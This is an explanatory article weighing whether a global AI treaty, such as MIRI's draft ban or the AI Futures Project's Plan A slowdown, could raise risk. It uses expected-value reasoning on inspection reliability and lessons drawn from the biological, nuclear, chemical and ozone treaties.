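# Could a global AI treaty do more harm than good?

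## The objection and the treaties it is aimed at

A global AI treaty would be a binding agreement among states, including the United States and China, that limits the development of the most capable AI systems. No such treaty exists, though researchers have written draft texts and detailed plans for one. Most advocates are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They doubt that anyone yet knows how to control such a system, and they want governments to ban or postpone its development until somebody does.

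Some opponents of a global AI treaty think rival powers would never sign one, and others think its rules would not work. A stronger objection is that a treaty could itself leave people worse off than if states had agreed to nothing.

### What the objection claims

The objection is that some AI treaties would have a worse expected outcome (the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability) than the no-treaty baseline. That baseline is what would probably happen without the treaty, including any domestic laws governments pass and any deterrence between rival states. Because the objection applies to particular treaty designs, a person can accept it for one draft and still support another.

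A little algebra shows what it depends on. Let B be the probability of catastrophe under the baseline, H the probability if the treaty holds, F the probability if it breaks down, and p the chance that it holds. Signing raises the total risk when

pH + (1 − p)F > B

which, as long as a breakdown is more dangerous than success, amounts to p < (F − B) / (F − H). Take some invented figures: a baseline risk of 10%, a risk of 5% under a treaty that holds, and 25% after a collapse. That treaty is a bad bet unless it has at least a 75% chance of lasting. Now raise the baseline risk to 90% and the risk after a collapse to 95%. A 6% chance of lasting is enough.

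*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, applies this reasoning to a slowdown during which chips pile up and could fuel a sudden burst of progress if the deal fails. It argues that someone who thinks the default path is 99% likely to end in human extinction loses little if the burst comes a hundred times faster. Someone who puts the default risk at 10%, and who expects a shortage of compute to prevent any runaway, could lose a great deal, because the failed deal would have created the runaway. Much of the disagreement over treaties is therefore about B, and estimates of B vary widely. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms humans at everything, and the majority gave a lower chance. Some prominent advocates of a slowdown think disaster is more likely than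 not.

A single probability of catastrophe does not capture the whole objection, however. A government might use the treaty's inspectors and chip registers against its own citizens even while the treaty was working exactly as written. Such harms also count against the treaty.

Two weaker claims often accompany this one. The first is that a treaty is unattainable. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues, for example, that China is a rising and confident power that may see no need for such an invasive bargain, given an American lead in AI models of perhaps eight months. That may be right, but it bears on whether anyone will offer the treaty. A government that does receive an offer still has to decide whether to accept it.

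The other weaker claim is that a treaty would be useless, because cheats would hide their chips or a new method would stay under its limits. A treaty that merely fails to bind would leave the risk at B and add only administrative costs. To show that it would do harm, a critic needs something more, such as evidence that governments would relax their other precautions because they believed the treaty protected them. That possibility is plausible enough to examine separately, but it does not follow from the treaty's weakness alone.

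Some supporters acknowledge that treaties have drawbacks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) list those of their own proposal near the start of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the fullest draft of a ban. The treaty would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, open some routes to authoritarian abuse, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They recommend it anyway because they judge a race to superintelligence to be worse. They also think the race carries more authoritarian risk than the treaty does, so they disagree with critics about whether the treaty would raise or lower that risk, as well as by how much.

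### Compute, training and why chips are the point of control

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They start with a network of adjustable numbers, hundreds of billions or more in the largest systems, and run an automated process that changes those numbers until the system performs well. Using the finished system, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. Training and inference both consist of enormous amounts of arithmetic. Compute means the computing power that performs it, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres.

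Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations in it, abbreviated FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ of them. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip whose speed is now used as a unit of measurement, performs a little under 10¹⁵ operations per second at the usual precision. One H100 running at full speed would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Developers who want a result in months have to connect thousands of chips, which makes them visible.

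Progress in AI also depends on better algorithms, but code is easy to copy and people carry ideas in their heads. Chips are physical objects, and very few firms can make the advanced ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors in them, and it uses lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory used alongside these processors. China has an emerging supply chain of its own, which Scher and colleagues think complicates the picture but does not yet change it much.

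Large data centres are also hard to hide, since they occupy big buildings and use a lot of power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The draft treaties limit chips and training computation as a proxy for capability, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. This proxy becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which 16 H100s can perform in about a week. Some advances also arrive all at once. The transformer,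 the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement roughly sevenfold by itself.

A treaty that controls chips must therefore either lower its limits every year, until they cover computers that ordinary people own, or control research too. Much of what critics dislike about the strictest proposals comes from the choice to control research.

### A ban: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

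Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which holds that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. They published their fifteen articles, with commentary, in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter and plainer version, followed in May 2026. The drafters call their figures best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them.

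Under Article I, no party may develop or deploy superintelligence, or allow anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. Because nobody knows where the point of no return lies, the parties also give up activities that materially advance toward superintelligence. Article II defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It also has the parties presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation was aiming for superintelligence. This presumption would apply to a firm that exceeded the limit with a harmless product as well as to a secret weapons project.

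The main numerical limits are these:

| Activity | Rule | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| New training below 10²² operations | Free | About a week on 16 H100s |
| New training from 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring | The upper end would take 16 H100s about two years |
| New training above 10²⁴ | Banned | DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Further training of models older than the agreement | Banned above 10²³ | In mid-2025, 50 to 100 existing models had taken more than 10²⁴ to train |
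| Holding chips outside monitored sites | At most 16 H100-equivalents in a cluster | About $500,000 of hardware in 2025 |

The ban thus begins below the level of models that people already use, though those models would stay available. Scher and colleagues set it that low to leave a margin for better algorithms, and because they could not say which scale of training is dangerous. Anyone planning a run in the monitored band (Article IV) would have to hand over the training code and an estimate of the run's size, and give supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would each have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques on an official whitelist, and officials could halt it if the model showed worrying abilities. Exemptions are possible for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety testing, among other uses.

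Articles V to VII deal with hardware. Each state would have to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. By the same deadline, it would have to submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days, and any transfer of chips would need 14 days' notice and prior approval. Private owners could keep their chips and continue using them for permitted work, though some would have to move them to a larger data centre and work remotely. MIRI compares the 16-chip limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would affect academics as well as big companies.

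Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Sales to countries outside the agreement would be refused by default, and the governing council could cap total annual production so that no state could stockpile chips and then quickly break out of the agreement. Inside the data centres, monitors could use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. They could also restrict the connections between chips, since training needs far more traffic between chips than inference does. If they could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off. The agreement would also permit devices that let the council disable chips remotely.

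Article VIII restricts four kinds of research: methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training across scattered sites, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. Officials would sort such work into a controlled class, which they would monitor, and a prohibited class. The ban on prohibited work also covers funding, teaching and publishing it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, remains unrestricted as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

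To check compliance, Article IX provides for interviews with researchers, monitoring of their employment, resident auditors in high-risk organisations, and national agencies that can impose penalties. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only around 5,000 technical staff. But they estimate that some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and about a million work for the relevant hardware companies. The burden of the research limits would depend largely on how far the monitoring had to extend beyond the 5,000.

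The United States and China would run all this through an Executive Council, of which they are initially the only members. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that does the daily work. In an emergency, the agency's Director-General could immediately tighten thresholds or research boundaries for thirty days. Amendments take effect when the council agrees, while other parties may only recommend them (Article XIV). Under Article X, a state must open a suspected site to a challenge inspection within 24 hours of the council's call. Because both members must agree to the call, it appears that either could block an inspection on its own soil. To cover this gap, the treaty relies on each country's own intelligence services and on asylum for whistleblowers.

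Enforcement proceeds in steps. A state that suspects another of cheating asks for an explanation, which is due in five days (Article XI). If the council then finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. Under Article XII, these begin with trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, and can escalate to cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The first set of measures can be skipped only in emergencies.

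Any party with credible evidence may take a Protective Action against a member or non-member, provided the action is necessary and proportionate. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards. A country may leave on twelve months' notice under Article XV, but it must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves, so in effect it does not regain the freedom to build advanced AI.

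The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties might lift the restrictions once researchers had shown for years that they could make AI pursue the goals its makers intend (the alignment problem) and controls on misuse were strong. They think this could take decades.

Readers who look up "the MIRI treaty" may instead find *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same training thresholds as the November draft and much of the same wording, but a different governing structure. A new International Superintelligence Agency conducts inspections. Every party has a vote in the agency's conference, and a council of fifteen, made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states, decides most questions by majority. The objection to rule by two governments,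 which applies to the November draft, therefore hardly applies to this one. Concerns about the reach of research controls apply more strongly, because the book's version has wider research limits that cover all AI paradigms beyond machine learning.

### A supervised slowdown: Plan A

The MIRI draft suits the AI of mid-2025, when its authors judged that models could not yet do much to advance AI research by themselves. Once models can, limits on training will not be enough, and inspectors would also have to monitor how people use finished models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be more invasive. By July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, put the median date for full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. His group's plan assumes that such systems are coming and is meant to govern their arrival.

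*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a year-by-year story, with technical supplements, in which the American and Chinese governments strike a deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen. Later that month, Kokotajlo summarised it under four principles in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

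The first is to buy time. The parties prohibit rapid "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same even faster. Progress continues, but at closer to the pace of past years.

The second is total research transparency, under which companies publish what happens in the data centres where they develop frontier models, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Data centres that serve customers stay private. Kokotajlo expects openness to speed up safety research and let outsiders see what values a company is putting into its AI.

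Under the third principle, AI spreads broadly enough that several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability and no single project builds an overwhelming lead. The first two principles should largely bring this about, since rivals can catch up when the leaders slow down and publish.

The fourth is that progress should be reversible. The number of chips would keep growing during the deal, so if it failed, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute. The plan therefore includes mutually assured compute destruction, which would let each side destroy or disable the other's AI chips if the deal failed.

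Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A* gives the clearest account of how the ceiling on capability would work. The post is by a contributor to the plan who speaks only for himself. Under the plan, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that each side can audit. They would then set a limit on how capable an AI may be, and both would raise it at the same time and rate.

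In the story, they pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Guards and other AIs keep these systems confined to secure data centres, where they work on alignment. If the systems cannot solve it, the pause can continue indefinitely. If they do, governments give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while humans keep control of day-to-day policy.

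Progress stays fast in the Plan A scenario, where the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. The objection that treaties halt progress therefore fits the MIRI draft much better than Plan A. Astral Codex Ten sets out the reasons Plan A's supporters have for avoiding a long delay. Arms control agreements tend to collapse within a few decades. The planners estimate that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and a rival who hid the remaining 1.5% might build something dangerous after a decade or more. And if algorithms and hardware keep improving, dangerous training will eventually be possible on equipment that nobody can track.

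The plan has no single global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, and other countries can verify what they are doing. When a critic suggested otherwise, the AI Futures Project denied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the deal would create a central planner for the world. The group treats the lack of one as a condition the plan has to work within.

The plan says little about how the countries would settle disagreements. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators do not. The two presidents argue, bargain and threaten, and eventually both countries ban it. A method counts as unsafe if most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, agree that it is. *Is it Actually a Deal?* attacks this point hardest, arguing that an agreement between rivals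 is supposed to replace contests of strength with a procedure, and that without one, governments would hesitate to make their economies vulnerable to each other. The AI Futures Project replied that transparency and the mutual threat to chips already improve on the status quo, and that it would welcome a better structure if someone proposed one.

The critic has the stronger argument about judging a treaty. We know what the MIRI draft would prohibit on its first day, but Plan A's prohibitions depend on deals that nobody has made. Anyone estimating Plan A's benefits therefore has to trust, in part, that the negotiators would choose well.

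### How a joint project differs

A third design would have states build advanced AI together. Scher and colleagues mention a joint global project, meant to remove the motive for racing, as one alternative to their ban. They reject it for now because they think an international body would know no better than a company how to align a superintelligence. But they also list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions, so a ban could eventually turn into a joint project.

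Some proposals for joint development leave out the two leading powers. The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) is addressed to "bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China, which would pool money, data and computing infrastructure. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries. Such a project would add a frontier developer without restricting any others, so it is not a global AI treaty, and objections to chip registers and research bans do not apply to it. A joint project that included the United States and China would need most of the mechanisms of a ban if it were to be the only developer, because it would have to stop everyone else. It would also own the most powerful AI system in existence, which raises the question of who would control it.

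The three designs carry different risks. A ban requires policing research for as long as it lasts, which its supporters expect to be a long time. A supervised slowdown allows far more science and commerce, but its collapse would be more dangerous because it lets chips accumulate. A joint project risks concentrating power. An objection to one design may not apply to the others, and headlines about "an AI treaty" seldom specify which design they mean.

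### The debate in late 2026

Public support for some limit came before any government took up the idea. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues conceded at the time that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. They instead outlined a gradual route that would start with a joint declaration and limited exchanges of information, followed by advance notice of large training runs, then shared tests of verification methods, and finally a binding agreement.

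Plan A brought the subject to a wider audience in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release and noted that Vice President JD Vance had read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. The planners put the chance that something like Plan A happens at only 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, a figure he defends by arguing that every alternative looks worse. He has also changed his mind about the order of events, and told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

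In September 2026, the leaders of AI laboratories called for pacing AI development, and speakers at the United Nations discussed the question. Neither the calls nor the speeches are binding. As of early December 2026, no treaty limits frontier AI development.

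## Whether the treaty would create false confidence

A treaty creates false confidence when governments and voters believe it protects them more than it does, and so take fewer other precautions. This can do damage even while the treaty remains in force and its inspectors report nothing wrong. The treaty would do harm overall only if the loss of those precautions increased risk more than the treaty's restraints reduced it.

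### What people stop doing once a treaty is in force

Governments have defences against dangerous AI besides a treaty. Intelligence agencies watch foreign laboratories, security teams protect power grids and hospitals from cyberattack, and health agencies prepare for engineered diseases. Funding for this work tends to depend on how much danger ministers see, so a treaty that appears to have removed the danger gives finance ministries a reason to cut it. Such cuts would be especially damaging under MIRI's draft ban, which relies on national intelligence services to find what the inspectors miss.

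A treaty can also create false confidence in domestic politics. Legislators who have ratified one may feel that they have dealt with AI, and campaigners for liability laws or compulsory testing may find that journalists and donors have lost interest. A modest treaty can then replace a stronger measure that was achievable. It can also make the stronger measure easier to achieve, as MIRI hopes its gradual route will, and nobody can tell in advance which will happen.

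A treaty may also restrain only the states that comply with it. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that rivals would use American restraint to catch up with the United States or even overtake it. They think AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, because inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code that companies and governments have strong reasons to keep secret. On this view, a signed treaty could be worse for the United States than open competition, in which it would at least not be holding back.

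Supporters of a ban question the motive to cheat. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a supplement on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a leader who understood superintelligence would not build it even in secret, since it would kill the builder too. The two sides disagree about what a hidden project could achieve. If it could gain lasting dominance, the honest states have made themselves weaker by stopping. If it could only cause a catastrophe, one secret project that is short of chips is still safer than several well-supplied public ones. The supplement concedes that some leaders may not see the danger, so it calls for strict monitoring and enforcement.

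Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense for either country only if it is confident enough that the other is also holding back. Perfect verification is impossible, so she would aim to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance becomes the better choice. A treaty therefore needs each side to have some confidence in the other's compliance, but that confidence becomes a problem when it exceeds what inspectors can verify.

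A treaty can also lose its value even if nobody cheats. Suppose it bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and never changes that figure. If training keeps becoming three times as efficient each year, then after three years a permitted run could achieve what would have taken 27 times as many operations as the limit when the treaty was signed. The annual reports could still show that every developer had complied.

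MIRI's draft treaty lets its governing council lower the limits, but both members must agree to any lasting change, so either government could keep a limit unchanged long after it had become too high to restrict much.

### What a clean inspection report is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival is running a hidden AI project. Inspectors search the rival's territory and find no violation. The government should now think a hidden project is less likely, but how much less depends on how good the inspectors are at finding one.

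Imagine 1,000 cases like this one. In 100 of them there is a hidden project, and in 900 there is none. Inspectors who catch 60% of hidden projects would find 60 and miss 40. They would report no violation in 940 cases, the 900 honest ones and the 40 they missed, so the chance of a hidden project after a clean report is 40 in 940, or about 4%. In general, with a prior probability q and a catch rate d, and assuming no false alarms, the remaining chance is

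q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

| Share of hidden projects the inspectors catch | Found, out of 100 | Missed | Chance of a hidden project after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 9.1% |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 4.3% |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 1.1% |

Weak inspectors do no harm if leaders know they are weak. A leader who knows that inspectors catch only 10% of violations will still see a 9% risk of undetected cheating and keep spending money to guard against it. A leader who wrongly believes that the same inspectors catch 90% will put that risk at about 1%, and may spend too little on protection as a result.

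Whether the gap changes a decision depends on how much the precaution costs. An intelligence programme might cost $1 billion a year and prevent $30 billion of damage if a hidden project existed. It would be worth keeping as long as the chance of a project was above 3.3%. The misinformed leader would cancel it, even though at the true risk it prevents an expected $2.7 billion of damage a year. The same leader would keep a programme that prevented the same damage for $100 million a year, because it would be worth the money even at a 1% risk. So false confidence mainly threatens expensive precautions, such as maintaining a large intelligence effort or keeping a research team ready to resume work.

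The error grows with time. If inspectors search every year and each search has an independent chance of finding the project, then after three clean reports the informed leader, who knows the catch rate is 10%, should put the risk at 7.5%. The leader who believes the rate is 90% will put it at about one in 9,000. In practice the searches may not be independent, because inspectors who missed a site once may miss it again for the same reason. The true risk then stays near 9% however many clean reports arrive.

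Small errors in estimating how well good inspectors perform also matter. If Plan A's inspectors traced 95% of existing chips instead of the expected 98.5%, they would miss more than three times as many chips as the planners had allowed for.

Leaders cannot learn from a clean record how often inspectors catch violations, because the record would be clean whether a rival complied or the inspectors missed its violations. They could learn something from trials in which one state hides a harmless test site and inspectors look for it. MIRI's gradual route includes shared tests of verification methods before any binding agreement, and those tests would be most useful if the governments published how often the inspectors failed.

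The example also leaves out deterrence. The 10% is an estimate of cheating under the treaty, and fear of exposure may already have lowered it. A reputation for catching 90% might make a weak inspection agency more effective, if potential cheats believed it. But a government planning a secret project would know far more about its own precautions than its rivals do, so it is the least likely to be fooled by that reputation.

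### The Biological Weapons Convention

The strongest historical evidence that a treaty can create false confidence comes from the 1972 convention banning the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States announced the end of its own offensive programme in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty. The British draft banned research and provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions (Leitenberg, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014).

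At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet Central Committee approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready to start production before a major war, and together they could make thousands of tons of agent within a year. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents, along with systems to deliver them.

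*Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes how Western governments reacted by moving or retiring their specialists, closing intelligence desks and cutting budgets. Meanwhile, much of the Soviet effort was growing behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that had 52 sites and probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height. The Defence Ministry's own facilities may have employed another 15,000.

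Warning signs did not renew Western governments' attention to the threat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that Western agencies alleged a breach of the convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident thirteen years later. Davis reports that in 1979, despite the leak, a senior British official called any biological weapons threat nebulous. Western experts persuaded their governments of the threat only between 1989 and 1991, after the director of a major Soviet laboratory had defected.

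All this fits the theory well, but it is hard to say how much of the neglect the treaty caused. Davis also blames the belief that only nuclear weapons mattered and President Nixon's 1969 declaration, which gave the impression that biological weapons did not work. He gives no figures for the budget cuts. He had worked on biological weapons for British intelligence, so he was describing the neglect of his own field. The American programme would have ended without the convention, and some of the specialists would have left anyway.

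Nor did the convention create the Soviet programme, which dated from 1928. Davis thinks Soviet leaders did not believe the Americans had really given up their weapons. The United States had helped to confuse them with false stories about a continuing American programme. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports a suggestion, from a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, that these stories may have led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax production. Leitenberg's 2014 account concludes that they did not affect the decision to violate the convention. Both judgements can be right if the stories influenced how much anthrax the Soviet Union made but not whether it cheated. Neither government had inspectors who could have corrected its mistake about the other.

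It is also unclear how much danger the West was in. Davis writes that intercontinental missiles carrying plague were available before 1985. Leitenberg found no evidence of such warheads, and thinks the delivery systems that did exist could not have reached the continental United States, apart from Alaska. They could have reached Europe and China, but the Soviet Union never used the weapons against either.

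Detection alone did not end the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close it. Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. A 1992 agreement provided for access to Russian military laboratories, but the talks on carrying it out collapsed in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014.

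The Soviet Union's secret violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is strong evidence against an AI treaty that relies on unverified promises, but much weaker evidence against one with inspectors in data centres. It also suggests that governments should protect their intelligence budgets after signing, and that MIRI's provision for sheltering whistleblowers is worth having. The defection that helped expose the Soviet programme came seventeen years after the convention was signed, which is a very long time in AI development.

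### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons, and the other members promised not to acquire any and to let International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check their nuclear material. Whether the treaty worked is disputed.

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* presents the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a failure. Four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since its ratification, and the article argues that American power did more than the treaty to keep the number so low. Most American allies went without nuclear weapons because they expected the United States to defend them. The article says Washington probably could not offer anything comparable to countries that gave up advanced AI. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement presents the same history as a success, because proliferation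 has been slow and no large nuclear war has happened.

Of the four nuclear-armed states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003, before its first nuclear test. It is the only one of the roughly 190 countries that joined to have later become one of the four. The four cases show that a determined state can stay out of a treaty or leave it, but not that members routinely cheat. Staying out or leaving would matter a great deal if one rogue AI project could cause a global catastrophe.

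A low rate of cheating on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prove that the treaty influenced its members, since countries that had no interest in a bomb had little reason to refuse to join. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Far fewer did, but a politician's warning is weak evidence of what would have happened without the treaty, and alliances were restraining the same countries at the same time.

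Iraq is the clearest example of inspectors giving false reassurance. It belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors check the nuclear material it had declared, but they had little power to look elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, including work at a site they had been visiting regularly. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a new model agreement that gave its inspectors more information and wider access. An AI treaty built mainly around a register of declared chips would have the same weakness as the inspections in Iraq unless inspectors could also search for undeclared chips.

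Nuclear states that signed the treaty kept the weapons they used to deter one another, so they could still rely on deterrence if the treaty failed. Under an AI ban, the leading powers would give up the development that some of their strategists see as their best defence, so they would rely far more heavily on the inspectors.

### Statistical studies of treaties

Conclusions drawn from individual cases depend on who picks the cases. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to determine whether treaties generally work by collecting the quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries. They found 224 studies, covering the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. When they combined results from the 82 higher-quality studies, they found that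 only trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects.

The team also compared design features of treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, had the potential to improve results. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that complaint, oversight and transparency mechanisms made no measurable difference. It also reports larger effects for agreements negotiated by smaller groups of countries.

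This counts against any AI treaty whose main provision is that states report to one another. It is more favorable to the MIRI draft, which begins with two governments and allows sanctions, sabotage and even military strikes. Plan A depends heavily on transparency, but the threat to each side's chips is meant to enforce it.

The synthesis is weaker evidence against arms control than its title suggests. It leaves out two-party agreements, including the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which are the nearest precedents for a deal between the United States and China. It combines studies of very different outcomes by converting each result to a Z-statistic, which measures how far the result is from zero relative to its uncertainty. Security treaties offer few countries and events to study, so even a large effect can have a low Z-statistic. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that treaties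 in these areas may not have worked or may have had too little rigorous study. States may also add oversight where they most expect cheating, which would make oversight look ineffective even if it helped.

Some treaties in the synthesis were associated with worsening outcomes. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations, including worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences when they break them.

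Oona Hathaway had proposed a similar explanation twenty years earlier in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), a study of genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the political representation of women in 166 countries over nearly forty years. After allowing for other influences, she found that countries that had ratified human rights treaties often had no better records than those that had not, and in several cases had worse ones. She argued that a government can earn credit by ratifying a treaty without giving up much, and that ratification can relieve the pressure on it to change. That is a form of false confidence among foreign critics.

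Later work casts doubt on the finding. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, argues that the human rights reports behind such studies have become stricter. Monitors now look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse, according to The Journalist's Resource's summary of his earlier research. A government that behaves as it did thirty years ago can therefore get a worse score today. Because more countries have ratified treaties over the same period, ratification appears to be linked to worse behaviour. When Fariss corrected for the changing standard, countries that had ratified treaties showed more respect for human rights.

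His correction does not prove that the treaties caused the improvement, because governments that already respect rights may be more willing to sign. Hug and Wegmann (2014) describe the quantitative evidence as mixed, but note that case studies credit campaigning organisations with considerable influence. Hathaway's result is therefore weak evidence against AI treaties.

The measurement problem applies to AI inspections. In the example of 100 hidden projects, good inspectors report 60 violations and poor ones report 10. A minister who took fewer reported violations as a sign of better compliance would put more trust in the treaty with poor inspectors.

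### Treaties that inspectors or scientists could check

Supporters of verification can point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 with its own inspectorate. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. No comparable process has taken place under the Biological Weapons Convention.

However, the inspectors could confirm only what governments declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators working for the United Nations and the inspectorate held the Syrian government responsible. But the inspectorate had reported for years that Syria's declaration contained gaps and inconsistencies, so other governments knew they could not rely on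 it and did not have the false confidence seen in 1970s Britain. An AI inspectorate could likewise publish what it had been unable to check along with what it had found.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has phased out 98% of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer worldwide, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an Earth.Org article that is otherwise critical of environmental treaties. The protocol also survived a serious case of cheating. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although countries had declared almost no production. The scientists could detect the violation from the air without anyone's permission. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

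The chemical weapons and ozone treaties had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Many armies had come to think chemical weapons had limited military value, and industry had substitutes for the ozone-damaging gases. Advanced AI is valuable, and its developers expect it to become more so. It is also harder to monitor. Atmospheric measurements can reveal emissions of ozone-damaging gases, but they cannot show how much AI training is happening worldwide. Satellites and power records can help reveal a large data centre. The success of both treaties shows that a treaty can be well worth having even when some parties cheat, provided someone outside the cheating government can notice.

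### The White House commitment of September 2026

Governments without a treaty can also put too much trust in weaker arrangements. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes its four points: monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment, measures to stop models from hacking other systems, outside audits, and a board-level committee to review progress.

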